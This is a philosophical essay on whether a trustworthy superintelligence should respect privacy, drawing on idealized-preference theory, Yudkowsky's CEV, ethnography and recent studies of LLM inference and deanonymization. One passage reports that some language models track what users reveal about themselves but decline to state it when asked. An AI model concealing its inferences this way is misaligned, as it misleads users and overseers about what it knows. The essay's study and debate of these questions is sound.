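Asking a person today wouldn't settle what she would want on full reflection, because she has neither the knowledge nor the time. Philosophers who rely on idealized preferences therefore imagine a procedure that starts from her present desires, beliefs and character, then corrects her mistakes, fills in what she doesn't know and lets her reflect. On these theories, the resulting wish is a better guide to her good than her original one. The theories differ mainly over how much to change her and what to do when different people's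 corrected wishes conflict.

### Advice from a better-informed self

In his 1986 article *Moral Realism*, the philosopher Peter Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and homesick abroad and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Railton then imagines a version of Lonnie who knows everything about the real Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances, and who reasons without error. This version would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for him.

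Railton asks what the adviser would want for the real Lonnie, not for himself. The adviser has no use for a guidebook, for example, but would want the real Lonnie to carry one.

Now take three neighbours. Joan's former husband once used her phone to follow her movements. She wants to be unobserved at home because she fears that whoever is watching will use what they see against her. Ruth has had no such trouble. She wants to be unobserved at home for its own sake, and says she would want it even if the watcher were an angel. Walter, who has epilepsy and lives alone, wants something to watch him day and night in case he has a seizure.

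Joan's wish rests on a false belief about the trustworthy observer, so her adviser wouldn't share her fear. But the adviser has to choose for the real Joan, who would still be afraid and would lie awake if the observer began watching her tomorrow. Her adviser would probably want the observer to wait until she had good grounds for trusting it, and then ask her permission. So even in Joan's case, the fact that she would agree if she knew the observer was trustworthy is a poor reason to watch her before she knows it.

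Ruth has no false belief about misuse to correct, so her adviser could learn every fact about the observer and still want her home left alone. But reflection might change her wish in another way. Perhaps Ruth's mother used to search her room, and what Ruth calls wanting privacy for its own sake is really an old dread of being scolded. Once she saw where the wish came from, she might lose it, or she might keep it, as people taught music by a frightening teacher sometimes go on loving music long after the fear has gone.

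If idealized preferences determine what is good for people, a defender of the misuse argument has to predict that everyone like Ruth would give up the wish on full reflection. That is a bold prediction about human psychology, and the observer's good behaviour is no evidence for it.

Better information can also weaken a wish to be observed. Walter's adviser would know if a wristband and a mattress sensor could detect dangerous seizures just as reliably as the observer. If they could, and Walter only wants to be safe, the adviser might see no need for the observer to read his letters. If Walter also finds it comforting that something knows him, the adviser might want it to go on reading them.

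### Whether the adviser speaks for the person

To advise Ruth well, her adviser would have to know what her life would be like, and how it would feel to her, both with and without the observer. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single adviser could know this about all the lives a person might lead. One of his examples is an Amish woman who doesn't know what the wider society could offer her. Part of what her life is like depends on that ignorance, which an adviser who knows everything can't share. Likewise, someone who knows all about the observer can't feel what it is like to write a page without ever thinking of a reader.

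Sobel considered having the adviser live each life in turn, with no memory of the others, and then regain all the memories at once. He doubted that we should trust the judgement of someone who had been through that. He also pointed out that an adviser with so much experience might see the real person's life as we see life after severe brain damage, and find little point in it. Ruth's adviser might similarly find her wish to keep her door closed quaint and childish.

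Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that so much information would change who the adviser is. How someone responds to a fact depends on her character, and taking in millions of facts about possible lives would require a character very unlike Ruth's. Ruth could then reasonably ask why this stranger's wishes should count as her own.

This objection is especially serious for privacy. A shy woman might want to be seen if she were not shy, but that doesn't show that her present wish for privacy is mistaken. An adviser who has lived thousands of lives may no longer be shy about anything, so the procedure could remove the wish for privacy by changing the kind of person she is.

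A more modest procedure would correct only Ruth's mistakes about facts that bear on the choice, and take only steps she could follow. We would have much better reason to call the result her own view. The procedure would also be more likely to leave her wish intact, because she already accepts the most relevant fact, that the observer would not harm her.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a similar procedure for all of humanity. Yudkowsky introduces it with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred wants box A in one sense and box B in another, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in the second sense Fred's volition.

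Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. The last condition matters because people form their views in company, so a mind developing alone would be a bad guide to what they would come to think. The superintelligence would act only where the resulting wishes agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, limits the superintelligence to what most existing people, idealized in this way, would predictably want in common.

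Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far to rely on an extrapolated wish. *Spread* is unpredictability. Ruth's volition has a large spread if she might end up wanting either to be observed or to be left alone, depending on things nobody can foresee. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as in someone who would resent the observer for watching him and feel neglected if it stopped. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as she is now. Joan's change of mind would be a short distance away, since she would readily agree once she saw good evidence. The distance would be medium if Ruth gave up her wish only after years of education and argument, and long if the present Ruth couldn't understand why she had given it up.

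Distance partly answers Rosati, because a wish counts for less the further it is from the person who is supposed to have it. But this mainly weakens the wish as a reason to change something, rather than as a reason to prevent a change. Yudkowsky wanted the system to be "conservative about saying 'yes'" and to listen carefully for "no". He considered an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can grasp. He thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes.

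The essay doesn't discuss privacy, but the same reasoning applies to it. If people would probably treasure places that nothing could see into on full reflection, we have a good reason not to eliminate the last of them, whereas the prediction that they would probably treasure being completely known is a poor reason to start reading everyone's diary today.

However, the asymmetry depends on what counts as a "yes". Observing every home looks like steering the world into one particular arrangement, which would need very wide agreement under Yudkowsky's rules. But Walter could say that observation would prevent him from dying alone on the kitchen floor, and that leaving his kitchen unobserved is the choice that needs justifying. His death would be even harder to reverse than Ruth's loss of privacy. Caution therefore favours privacy most clearly where people who need observation can still have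 it by asking.

#### What happens to the disagreement

Yudkowsky thought that under CEV, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If six people in ten vaguely liked the idea of observing every home, and one in ten objected as strongly as Ruth, the system might do nothing.

It might also find agreement on who should decide. Walter doesn't benefit when the observer reads Ruth's letters, and Ruth isn't harmed when it watches him sleep, so both could accept a rule that it stays out of a home unless the people living there invite it in. Joan, who might invite it in next year, could accept that rule too. Yudkowsky hoped that people would end up living under a few general rules they could understand, without a superintelligence optimizing every detail of their lives. He also wanted the system to leave options open wherever it couldn't predict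 what humanity would choose. Letting each household choose would fit both ideas. Some disputes would remain. When Ruth visits Walter, for example, either she has to put up with the observer or he has to switch it off.

But nothing in CEV guarantees this outcome. Within days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that his rules about caution and agreement described a pleasant place to live. He thought people might choose those rules later, but that the rules shouldn't constrain the process from the start. He also refused to begin by giving each individual their own wish, arguing that a collective process could later hand decisions to individuals, while a process built on individuals could never revise its rules about how they affect one another.

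Yudkowsky accepted that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. One questioner was very uncomfortable with this but couldn't say why. Yudkowsky thought the discomfort came from a belief that certain things are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. He argued that the system could learn about such inalienable rights only from the people who believe in them, and that if he wrote down ten himself, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that people's extrapolated volition would produce a bill of rights, but he wouldn't build one in. Under CEV, Ruth's closed door would be safe only if enough other people, after reflecting, wanted her to have it.

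### Whether the wish for privacy is deep or local

How many people would side with Ruth depends partly on where the wish for privacy comes from. If it is a habit of societies rich enough for people to have their own rooms, people may be less likely to keep it after reflection than if it is found everywhere.

In his 1977 article *Privacy Regulation: Culturally Universal or Culturally Specific?*, the psychologist Irwin Altman defined privacy as selective control over access to oneself, which includes opening up as well as shutting people out. He reviewed ethnographies, including several of societies that seemed to have almost no privacy, and concluded that people everywhere can regulate how accessible they are, but do so in very different ways.

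The Mehinaku of central Brazil were one of his test cases. They lived in large shared houses around an open plaza, where everyone could see who was coming and going, and they could recognize each other's footprints. But they also had hidden paths and clearings in the forest, avoided entering other families' houses, and spent long periods in seclusion. In Java, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz found thin-walled houses that people wandered in and out of freely. Geertz thought the Javanese kept others at a distance through politeness and emotional restraint instead.

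Similar evidence comes from the Siriono of Bolivia, whom Allan Holmberg studied in the early 1940s. He reported that as many as fifty hammocks might hang in a hut of about 500 square feet. Couples had sex more often in the forest than in the hut, mainly because the hut gave so little privacy. They may have had other reasons to prefer the forest, but the crowded hut is poor evidence that they didn't mind being seen.

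These cases count against the view that privacy is a recent Western invention, but they are weaker evidence that everyone wants what Ruth wants. Altman defines privacy so broadly that almost any society would count as having it if its members could avoid one another at all. He also relied on other researchers' descriptions, and a researcher who badly misses being alone may be especially quick to notice the ways locals manage it.

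Like people who leave villages for cities, these villagers were avoiding other people, and the trustworthy observer wouldn't stop them. But their methods wouldn't let them avoid the observer itself. Even the Javanese one would fail if the observer could see people's feelings as well as their behaviour. We can't tell from the ethnographies whether the villagers would have minded.

The cross-cultural record makes it somewhat more likely that many people would still want privacy after reflecting, but it can't show that they would want it from a harmless observer. People may give up even a universal wish once they reflect on it. People in a great many societies have wanted revenge, for example, and many of them give it up when they think about the consequences. People can also keep a less common desire after reflection, such as a love of chess.

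### Wishes that adapt to being watched

Children who grew up under the observer might sincerely say that they didn't want privacy. Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster argued that satisfying a preference formed this way may not make someone better off, because the person has come to want only what is available. If the children don't want privacy only because they can't have it, their contentment is weak evidence of what is good for them.

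Defenders of the observer can make the same complaint about Ruth. She grew up among people who gossip and judge, and her wish may have adapted to them. Anyone who discounts the children's wishes as a product of their surroundings can't fairly take hers at face value.

People could compare life with and without the observer by trying both. Suppose a hundred people who grew up under the observer spend five years in a town it can't see into, and a hundred people from the town spend five years under the observer. They then choose where to live. If 80 in each group choose the life they have just got used to, we learn little beyond the effect of habit. If 80 in each group choose the town, recent habit can't be the explanation, because the two groups have just lived in opposite conditions. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the observer would remember the early lives of those who grew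 up under it, and some of them might see little point in hiding from something that already knew them so well.

CEV faces the same difficulty at the stage where people have "grown up farther together", because the system has to model them growing up in a particular world. They may come to accept being observed if that world has the observer in it, or to cherish being alone if it doesn't. Yudkowsky would extrapolate people as they would wish to be extrapolated, but those wishes have also adapted to their surroundings. The system could model both worlds and act only on what people wanted in both. Where their wishes differed, that would count as spread, and Yudkowsky's rule was then to leave the options open. A society could go on finding out which life people preferred only if it kept some unobserved towns for comparison.

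### Whose concept of privacy

Even if people's wishes were stable, a superintelligence might have trouble working out what they applied to. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants as a superintelligence might serve humans. He writes short memoirs by these humans, who each try to do what the ants want in a different way.

In one memoir, the humans treat the anthill as a sacred concept that they may not modify. They fill Mars with laboratories to protect the ants from new diseases, and plan to steer the Earth to safety as the sun changes. But they can't take any ants to other planets, because that would alter the anthill, even though the ants might have liked to go. In another memoir, a council tries to determine what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that they would probably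 like to travel close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that such questions have meaningful answers, since ants that could understand them would be a different kind of creature, and Rosati had much the same worry about Ruth's adviser.

Both memoirs suggest ways an observer could get privacy wrong, though Conitzer isn't writing about privacy. Even if the observer treated the home as sacred, and never put a camera in one or read a page kept there, it might still use Ruth's walk, her shopping and how long her lamp stayed on to work out what she had written. Her walls and curtains would then no longer give her the privacy she wanted them for.

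Suppose instead that the observer asks what Ruth would want if she understood all the kinds of knowledge it could have. It might be able to predict her reaction to any piece of news without knowing anything she would call a secret. Her idea of privacy comes from experience with people who watch, listen and gossip, and may not settle whether this is a loss. The observer would have to decide how to extend her idea to this case, and its answer could depend more on its own views than on hers. Conitzer raises this concern about the council. If the council gave up on interpretation and maximized the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own conclusions about what was good for them.

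The analogy is limited because Ruth, unlike an ant considering spaceships, can say that she doesn't want to be known beyond what she chooses to show. A request that general covers methods she has never imagined, just as a man who says "don't tell my sister" rules out every way of telling her. The observer could describe unclear cases to her as well as it could, and treat them as forbidden until she decided. Conitzer considers the possibility that a superintelligence might be only moderately beyond us, so that people could still usefully weigh in with a lot of effort and help, but he doesn't find it very plausible.

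He also notes that if there are moral facts, a superintelligence would be more likely than people to discover them. It might then find out whether observing Ruth is wrong without interpreting her concepts. But then her own standards would no longer decide the question, and the trustworthy observer is supposed to serve what is good for her by those standards.

### Reading people to learn whether they may be read

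People might welcome the observer on full reflection, but finding this out could require the same private information that the observer would need their permission to collect. Yudkowsky expected the system to work from information about each person that "might include a complete readout of your brain-state", or from an approximate model of their mind. Later designs, such as one by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, also depend on models of individual people. If the observer scanned Ruth's brain to learn whether she would mind being observed, it would already have observed her before it had the answer.

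Yudkowsky considered a similar problem, in which a system learns to predict people successfully and then predicts that they wouldn't want a mere machine to predict them. He thought that such an attempt would fail early, visibly and harmlessly. It would be harmless to someone like Joan, who fears only what might follow from being known. But by the time the system discovered that Ruth didn't want to be known at all, it would already know her better than anyone else did, and deleting its model of her would end the intrusion but wouldn't undo it.

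The system might not need so much detail. Yudkowsky allowed that very crude models, based on little information, might be enough to predict some of what humanity would want. They could perhaps predict whether people would prefer unobserved homes by default, and surveys, novels and the history of door locks might provide much of the evidence needed. But crude models are better at estimating how many people would agree with Ruth than at predicting whether Ruth herself would change her mind.

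The system could instead model only volunteers and generalize from them, but people who care about privacy are less likely to volunteer. Suppose that 40% of people would, after full reflection, want their homes unobserved. Four fifths of them refuse to let the system model them, while only a tenth of the others refuse. The volunteers then consist of 8% of the population who would want unobserved homes and 54% who would not. Judging by them, the system would estimate that about 13% of people would want unobserved homes, less than a third of the true figure. It could correct for this if it knew how refusals were related to people's reflective wishes, but to know that, it would have to learn about the people who refused.

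The observer could spare Ruth forty years of unwanted observation by believing her when she says no. Modelling her mind once could also spare her those years, and she might think the scan worthwhile for that reason, but the observer needs it only if it is prepared to act against her answer.

For most adults, the observer could get much of the benefit of extrapolation by giving them information and asking what they want. It could show Joan the evidence that it was trustworthy and ask her again in a year. It could tell Walter about the wristband. Some people would still refuse for bad reasons and miss help they would have been glad of, which is a real loss. Yudkowsky thought people should accept this loss when they help one another. He wrote that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, because humans are unreliable at extrapolation and too fond of interfering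 in other people's lives for their own good. He added that different precautions apply to a superintelligence, which might extrapolate far more reliably. But greater reliability doesn't remove the circularity, because the superintelligence would still have to read Ruth's mind to extrapolate her wishes.

Infants and people with advanced dementia can't say how much privacy they want. Somebody has to decide for them, as parents and guardians do now. The superintelligence could begin with what their family knows and anything they said while still able to choose.

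### What developers tell their models

Today's chatbots raise these problems on a small scale, because they remember what people tell them and can guess what people would want. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to setting firm rules, which it thinks make most sense where, for example, errors would be very costly. Under this approach, Claude would mostly have to weigh privacy against other considerations case by case. A commentary from the University of Oxford (2026) counts privacy among the constitution's ethical standards. It adds that the text never uses the term "human rights", whereas the 2023 version referred to the UN's Universal Declaration.

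OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, ruled out using them for mass surveillance and committed the company to protecting people's privacy when they interact with AI. OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it adds a section on using context and memory proportionately and respecting privacy and the user's control, though OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

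Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a user who has told ChatGPT about her pregnancy and asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should mention only dietary restrictions. In another example, a user wants a birthday invitation for his friend Leo, who has recently stopped drinking, and ChatGPT should suggest ramen and mini-golf without saying why. The trustworthy observer would need this kind of discretion, which deals with what other people find out. But ChatGPT already has the information about the pregnancy and about Leo, who may never have agreed to that.

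Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples give little guidance for hard cases because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once. The restaurant email fits his complaint, since hardly anyone would think of announcing a pregnancy in it. A case would be harder if keeping the secret made the message much less useful, as with the observer's detour round the free wine.

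OpenAI's guidance favours what people actually decide over what they might want on full reflection. Clubic reports that ChatGPT may help a user think twice about an angry email he could regret sending, but must never treat its prediction of what he wants as his decision. If he has asked it to stop him ordering sweets on impulse and then asks for a chocolate dessert, it should check once whether he means to make an exception, and order the dessert if he says yes. An observer that followed the same rule could ask Ruth once whether she understood what she was refusing, and then leave her home unobserved.

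## Whether a superintelligence could leave people their privacy

Leaving Ruth's home unobserved would do little to protect her privacy if a superintelligence could work out from the street what went on inside. Her privacy would depend on how much the system could infer from the ordinary traces she left, and on whether it would refrain from doing so.

### What ordinary traces give away

According to the forum essay *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, cheap machine intelligence will change what people can keep private by recording more information, processing more of it and interpreting it better. Better interpretation is the hardest to guard against, because people don't know which of their features are informative. An ordinary camera can detect someone's heartbeat from slight changes of colour in their face, and a change in heartbeat is a clue to what they are thinking. The essay also cites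 a program that Wang and Kosinski trained in 2018 to guess from dating photos whether someone was gay. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people and 50% for chance. Critics replied that the program mainly picked up how people had chosen to style themselves, but people can only change those choices to protect their privacy if they know which ones are revealing.

What people type can also reveal things they haven't stated. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described themselves and used a language model to infer personal traits from the remaining messages. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, where 1 is perfect. The first 5% of a history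 contained most of the evidence about country and gender. But the model relied heavily on stereotypes, such as treating technical questions as a sign that the user was a man. It misclassified half the women as men and placed nobody aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could name the people behind anonymized accounts. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave a description of each user to an agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and cost one to four dollars per user. Most pseudonymous users would be harder to identify, because people who link their accounts aren't trying to hide. One reader of the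 forum essay said the journalist Kelsey Piper had found that Claude Opus 4.7 could reliably recognize her as the author of unpublished text. Another suggested having a model paraphrase one's writing to disguise it, but this only suits people willing to show the model the original.

People reveal more when they are looking for help. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model extracted an average of nine personal attributes from each of 240 conversations. But the conversations were synthetic, and the details disclosed in them differed from those in the comparison set. Age, for example, came up in 47% of the 240 conversations and 88% of the comparison set.

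A superintelligence would make far fewer mistakes about people than today's models do, so some people would lose the privacy those mistakes accidentally give them. For example, a 48-year-old woman who asks ChatGPT about databases keeps a little privacy if the model assumes she is a young man.

But even a superintelligence can't extract information that the traces don't contain. If the diarist would have left exactly the same traces whether or not she had written the angry letter to her sister, they give the observer no reason to change its estimate of how likely she is to have written it. The observer might infer from a search for train times that her sister was on her mind, but it could hardly recover the sentence she crossed out. A closed diary would therefore still keep some things private, though probably fewer than she would expect.

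Lermen and colleagues say their system used clues a skilled investigator would notice and mainly made the work cheaper. A superintelligence would have time to look for everyone's secrets, so people would have to rely on its restraint. The forum essay describes three ways to respond when hidden facts become easy to discover: accept them, exclude the people they apply to, or pretend not to know. Its author likes pretending least but admits that laws against racial discrimination depend on it. But "pretending not to know" covers several kinds of restraint, which protect different things.

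### Where the observer could hold back

If the observer wants to respect the diarist's wish to keep her drinking to herself, it can at least not tell anyone what it knows. This protects her from the headteacher's reaction and her sister's, and lets her go on showing each of them a different side of herself. Davison says that one way God respects people's privacy is by not telling others the intimate details of their lives. But staying silent doesn't change what the observer itself thinks of her.

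If the observer also avoids *using* what it knows, it protects her choices. It can't use her drinking to steer her, or treat her differently from a woman who doesn't drink. This is hard because other facts can stand in for the one it has to ignore. In the forum essay, a former data scientist describes how facts that are each lawful to use can add up to a proxy for race. Statisticians developed methods for detecting such proxies. Language models may have a similar problem. *DAIQ* (2025) tests whether models guess a user's gender or race from questions that contain no clue to either, and reports evidence that such guesses can shape the answers. The observer would have to check its advice for such effects. Its advice would also be worse whenever her drinking was relevant, as on the night of the free wine.

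*Not attending* means not dwelling on information the observer already has, as when a nurse hears a feverish patient's confessions and gives them no further thought. In *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, Persson and Savulescu (2022) count paying special attention to information, or trying to suppress it, as a mental act, but they don't count acquiring it as one. An observer that stored the diary without considering it would largely preserve the diarist's privacy itself, but not her security, since someone could still get the file and misuse it.

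*Not inferring* protects facts that the observer has never been told but could work out. Today's language models are bad at this. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated conversations in which users asked three small models for advice about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. They then used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states, to detect what each model had inferred about the user. All three drew conclusions from stereotypes, especially about gender and race, without being asked. Some also kept track of what users had said about themselves but declined to state it when asked directly, so a model's silence is not evidence that it has inferred nothing.

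Neplenbroek and colleagues also used the probes to adjust a model's internal state so that it matched what the user had said rather than the stereotype. Engineers might one day use a similar method to prevent a system from reaching certain conclusions. This would be much harder with a superintelligence, which could probably reach the same conclusion in many different ways.

The strictest restraint is *not collecting* the diary at all. Then there is no file to steal, and a diarist who knows that no one else is reading can write a bad first draft in peace. But her drinking stays secret only if the observer also refrains from inferring it from other information.

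### Deciding what not to know

Falls-Corbitt and McLain's argument that God refrains from knowing some things starts from autonomy. They think respecting a woman's autonomy means letting her choices, especially her well-informed ones, largely determine what happens to her. So if she doesn't want others to know something about her, they have a duty not to find it out, unless something more important overrides that duty. Falls-Corbitt and McLain hold that God treats people the same way, letting them choose whether and when to disclose themselves to him.

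Davison objects that God could not choose to avoid knowing something. People can do so because they control how they learn, for example by staying out of a room. But on the traditional view, God keeps the whole world in existence and cooperates in everything that happens, so it is hard to see how he could fail to know about any of it. This objection doesn't apply to a superintelligence, because it doesn't sustain the world and it learns about a room through cameras and microphones that it can switch off.

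Another of Davison's objections does apply to a superintelligence. What counts as private differs from person to person. A salary, for example, may be secret for some people but public record for others. God would have to know what each person regarded as private before he could avoid knowing it. But what people regard as private is itself revealing, which is why they put off a nosy question with "It's a long story" instead of "That's a private matter". Davison suspects that even God could not solve this problem.

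The observer would face the same puzzle if the diarist had to mark the pages it must not read. It could guess roughly what was on a single closed page dated the morning after the staff party. If every diary stayed shut until its writer opened it, a closed page would reveal very little. The observer would then be respecting a boundary, such as a cover or a front door, that it could recognize without knowing what was behind it. It would miss many pages that their writers would gladly share, but the writers could still show it those pages.

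Iain M. Banks imagined a boundary of this kind in his novels about the Culture, a society largely run by superintelligent machines called Minds. The Minds can read human thoughts, but by custom they don't, and in *Excession* (1996) other Minds shun a ship that does. The custom is easy to state, and people can rely on it without understanding anything else about how a Mind works. But it doesn't cover inference, and a Mind that talks to someone every day must guess a good deal of what she is thinking. The novels are also not evidence of whether a real superintelligence would keep such a custom. Banks's Minds face the disapproval of other Minds if they break it, and a single superintelligence would not.

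### Learning what people value

A superintelligence that kept out of people's lives might find it harder to serve them, because it is supposed to follow their own standards and has to learn them somehow. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that nobody can adequately describe human values in a set of rules, so AI systems should learn them statistically. He calls his design "collectivist and intrusive" and says it goes against his somewhat libertarian instincts. He proposes it anyway because he fears that a libertarian approach would lead to competition between powerful AI systems, which might be dangerous for people.

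Letting people opt out could make such a design less intrusive, depending on what the opt-out covered. Hibbard imagines a company called Omniscience that supplies everyone with an electronic companion to talk to. Its central AI combines what it learns about each customer into a detailed model of society, including who influences whom. A woman who refused a companion would still appear in this model, because her friends would mention her to their companions. She would lose the companion's help, and the system would still know a lot about her unless opting out also covered what it could infer from other people.

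A superintelligence could learn what people in general value without observing everyone. With a random sample of about 9,600 people, it could estimate the share who hold some view to within one percentage point, 19 times out of 20, whether the population is a million or eight billion. The people who agree to let a machine watch them are not a random sample, but many of those who refuse would still answer questions. People who can't state their values as rules can usually say which of two outcomes they would prefer, so their preferences would count without anyone watching how they live.

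The observer would need more than a sample of people to serve the diarist herself, since her values may differ from the average person's. It could also ask her about them. It would learn less from her answers than from forty years of diaries, so its help would sometimes be worse.

### Answering one question and no others

Surveillance often exposes far more than the watcher needs to know. Garfinkel (2018) gives the example of a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. If she opens the bag, she sees everything else the owner is carrying. If she uses a dog that can smell explosives, she learns only whether there is a bomb, and the owner can hear for himself whether the dog barks. In 2020 Andrew Trask, Garfinkel and others called this idea structured transparency, meaning that a watcher gets only the information people have agreed to give it.

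Garfinkel illustrates how this could work with data using the example of a man who robs three banks. The police want to know which phones were near each bank when it was robbed. The old method is to collect the records of the nearest phone masts, covering tens of thousands of people, and look for a name that appears in the records for all three robberies. A 2014 paper that Garfinkel describes showed how to get the names on all three lists without learning any others.

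One way to do this uses a form of scrambling in which the order of the steps makes no difference. Suppose a different company runs each mast, and the companies have secret numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. A company scrambles a phone number *x* by raising it to the power of its secret number and keeping the remainder after division by a very large prime. Each list passes through all three companies. Because

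((*x*^*a*)^*b*)^*c* = ((*x*^*b*)^*c*)^*a*,

a phone number that was on all three lists ends up as the same scrambled value on each. The companies unscramble only the values that match. As long as they keep their secret numbers to themselves, nobody can read the rest.

Suppose the city has a million phones and each mast recorded 10,000 of them. If people moved about independently, an innocent person's phone would have one chance in a million of being on all three lists, so the police could expect to find the robber's number and about one other. In reality, a courier who delivers to banks would be much more likely than most people to be on all three. The police would still have two or three people to question, and would have learned nothing about nearly 30,000 others.

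A program on the diarist's own computer could treat her diary in the same way. It might check each entry for a plan to poison a reservoir and send the observer only a yes or a no. People would have to limit how many questions the observer could ask, as well as their subject. Thirty-three yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one person among eight billion, because 2 to the power of 33 is about 8.6 billion. A few hundred answers could describe a marriage quite well.

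Another difficulty is that plots, unlike explosives, have no smell to detect. A program too simple to understand the diary would catch only plotters who used obvious words. To catch the others, a program would have to understand what it read, so the diarist would have a reader again. That reader could forget each page at once and tell the observer nothing about her marriage. She would lose much less privacy to it than to an observer that remembered everything, but she might still prefer to have no reader.

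Garfinkel also describes a way to prove to the public that an authority is still following a procedure they approved, without publishing the details. He traces the method to a 2016 paper by Joshua Kroll. Such a proof would give the diarist some evidence that the program was checking only for the agreed plot. But it covers only the program and the data it receives, so it can't rule out other surveillance, such as a microphone in the lamp.

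### What happens behind the closed door

A superintelligence that does not look into homes cannot prevent harm there unless it learns of the danger some other way. *Divine Omniscience and Human Privacy* similarly concludes that God could not be the perfect judge of all things if he limited his knowledge to respect people's privacy. The harm that goes unprevented falls heavily on people who have little power in their own homes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who warned in 1989 that privacy can be used to cover up abuse.

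Suppose a man in the flat above the diarist's regularly beats his six-year-old stepson, and nobody outside the family knows. With a camera in every kitchen, the observer would have seen the first blow.

If the observer looks only on request, the diary stays private until the diarist chooses to share it. She could call the observer from any room, so an attacker would have little time before help came. But the boy may be too afraid to call, because his stepfather has threatened him. The rule also has to settle whose request counts. If one adult could invite the observer to watch the whole household, a jealous husband could use it against his wife. If every adult had to agree, the stepfather would refuse. A better rule would let anyone in the home, including a child, call for help at any time, and nobody could give up that right on another person's behalf. Some device would have to listen for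 the call, as a phone listens for its wake phrase.

If a rule let the observer look when someone was in grave danger, the observer could reach the boy even if he never called. Davison gives the example of a doctor who may read an unconscious patient's medical bracelet without consent. The doctor can already see that the patient needs help. The observer would also need some sign of danger from outside the flat, such as the boy's bruises, his absences from school or the way he flinches at the gate. Working out from these signs that he is being hurt would take the same kind of inference that could reveal the diarist's drinking, so a complete ban on inferring private matters would leave the boy undiscovered. The rule could instead let the observer search public traces only for signs of serious violence.

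Suppose there is serious violence in 5,000 of a city's million homes. A search that flags 90% of these homes and 1% of the others would flag 4,500 violent homes and 9,950 peaceful ones. The observer would look into fewer than 15,000 homes instead of a million, but more than two thirds of those households would have done nothing to deserve it, and the search would miss 500 violent homes. A superintelligence should do better, and it could often talk to the child alone before switching on any camera, but it would still miss a violent man who let no sign of it show outside the home.

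To catch him as well, a society could install a sealed detector in every home that recognized the sounds of serious violence and reported nothing else. Violence is easier to recognize by sound than a plot is, so the detector wouldn't have to follow conversations or read diaries, though it would miss quiet forms of abuse. People might also extend the list of things it reported. According to *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, fears about terrorism and war will lead to mass surveillance, and less urgent uses will follow. A trustworthy observer would not add to the list on its own, but voters might ask it to add burglary and later benefit fraud.

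None of these measures involves reading the diarist's diary. The strongest reason to read it would be that some people confess in their diaries to things no detector would pick up. The stepfather might be one of them, but to find him this way the observer would also have to read the diaries of everyone with nothing to confess. It could estimate how many children the other measures were missing, partly by asking adults what had happened to them at home as children. Most people would probably refuse to have their diaries read if the other measures missed one child in a generation, but many would agree if they missed thousands every year.
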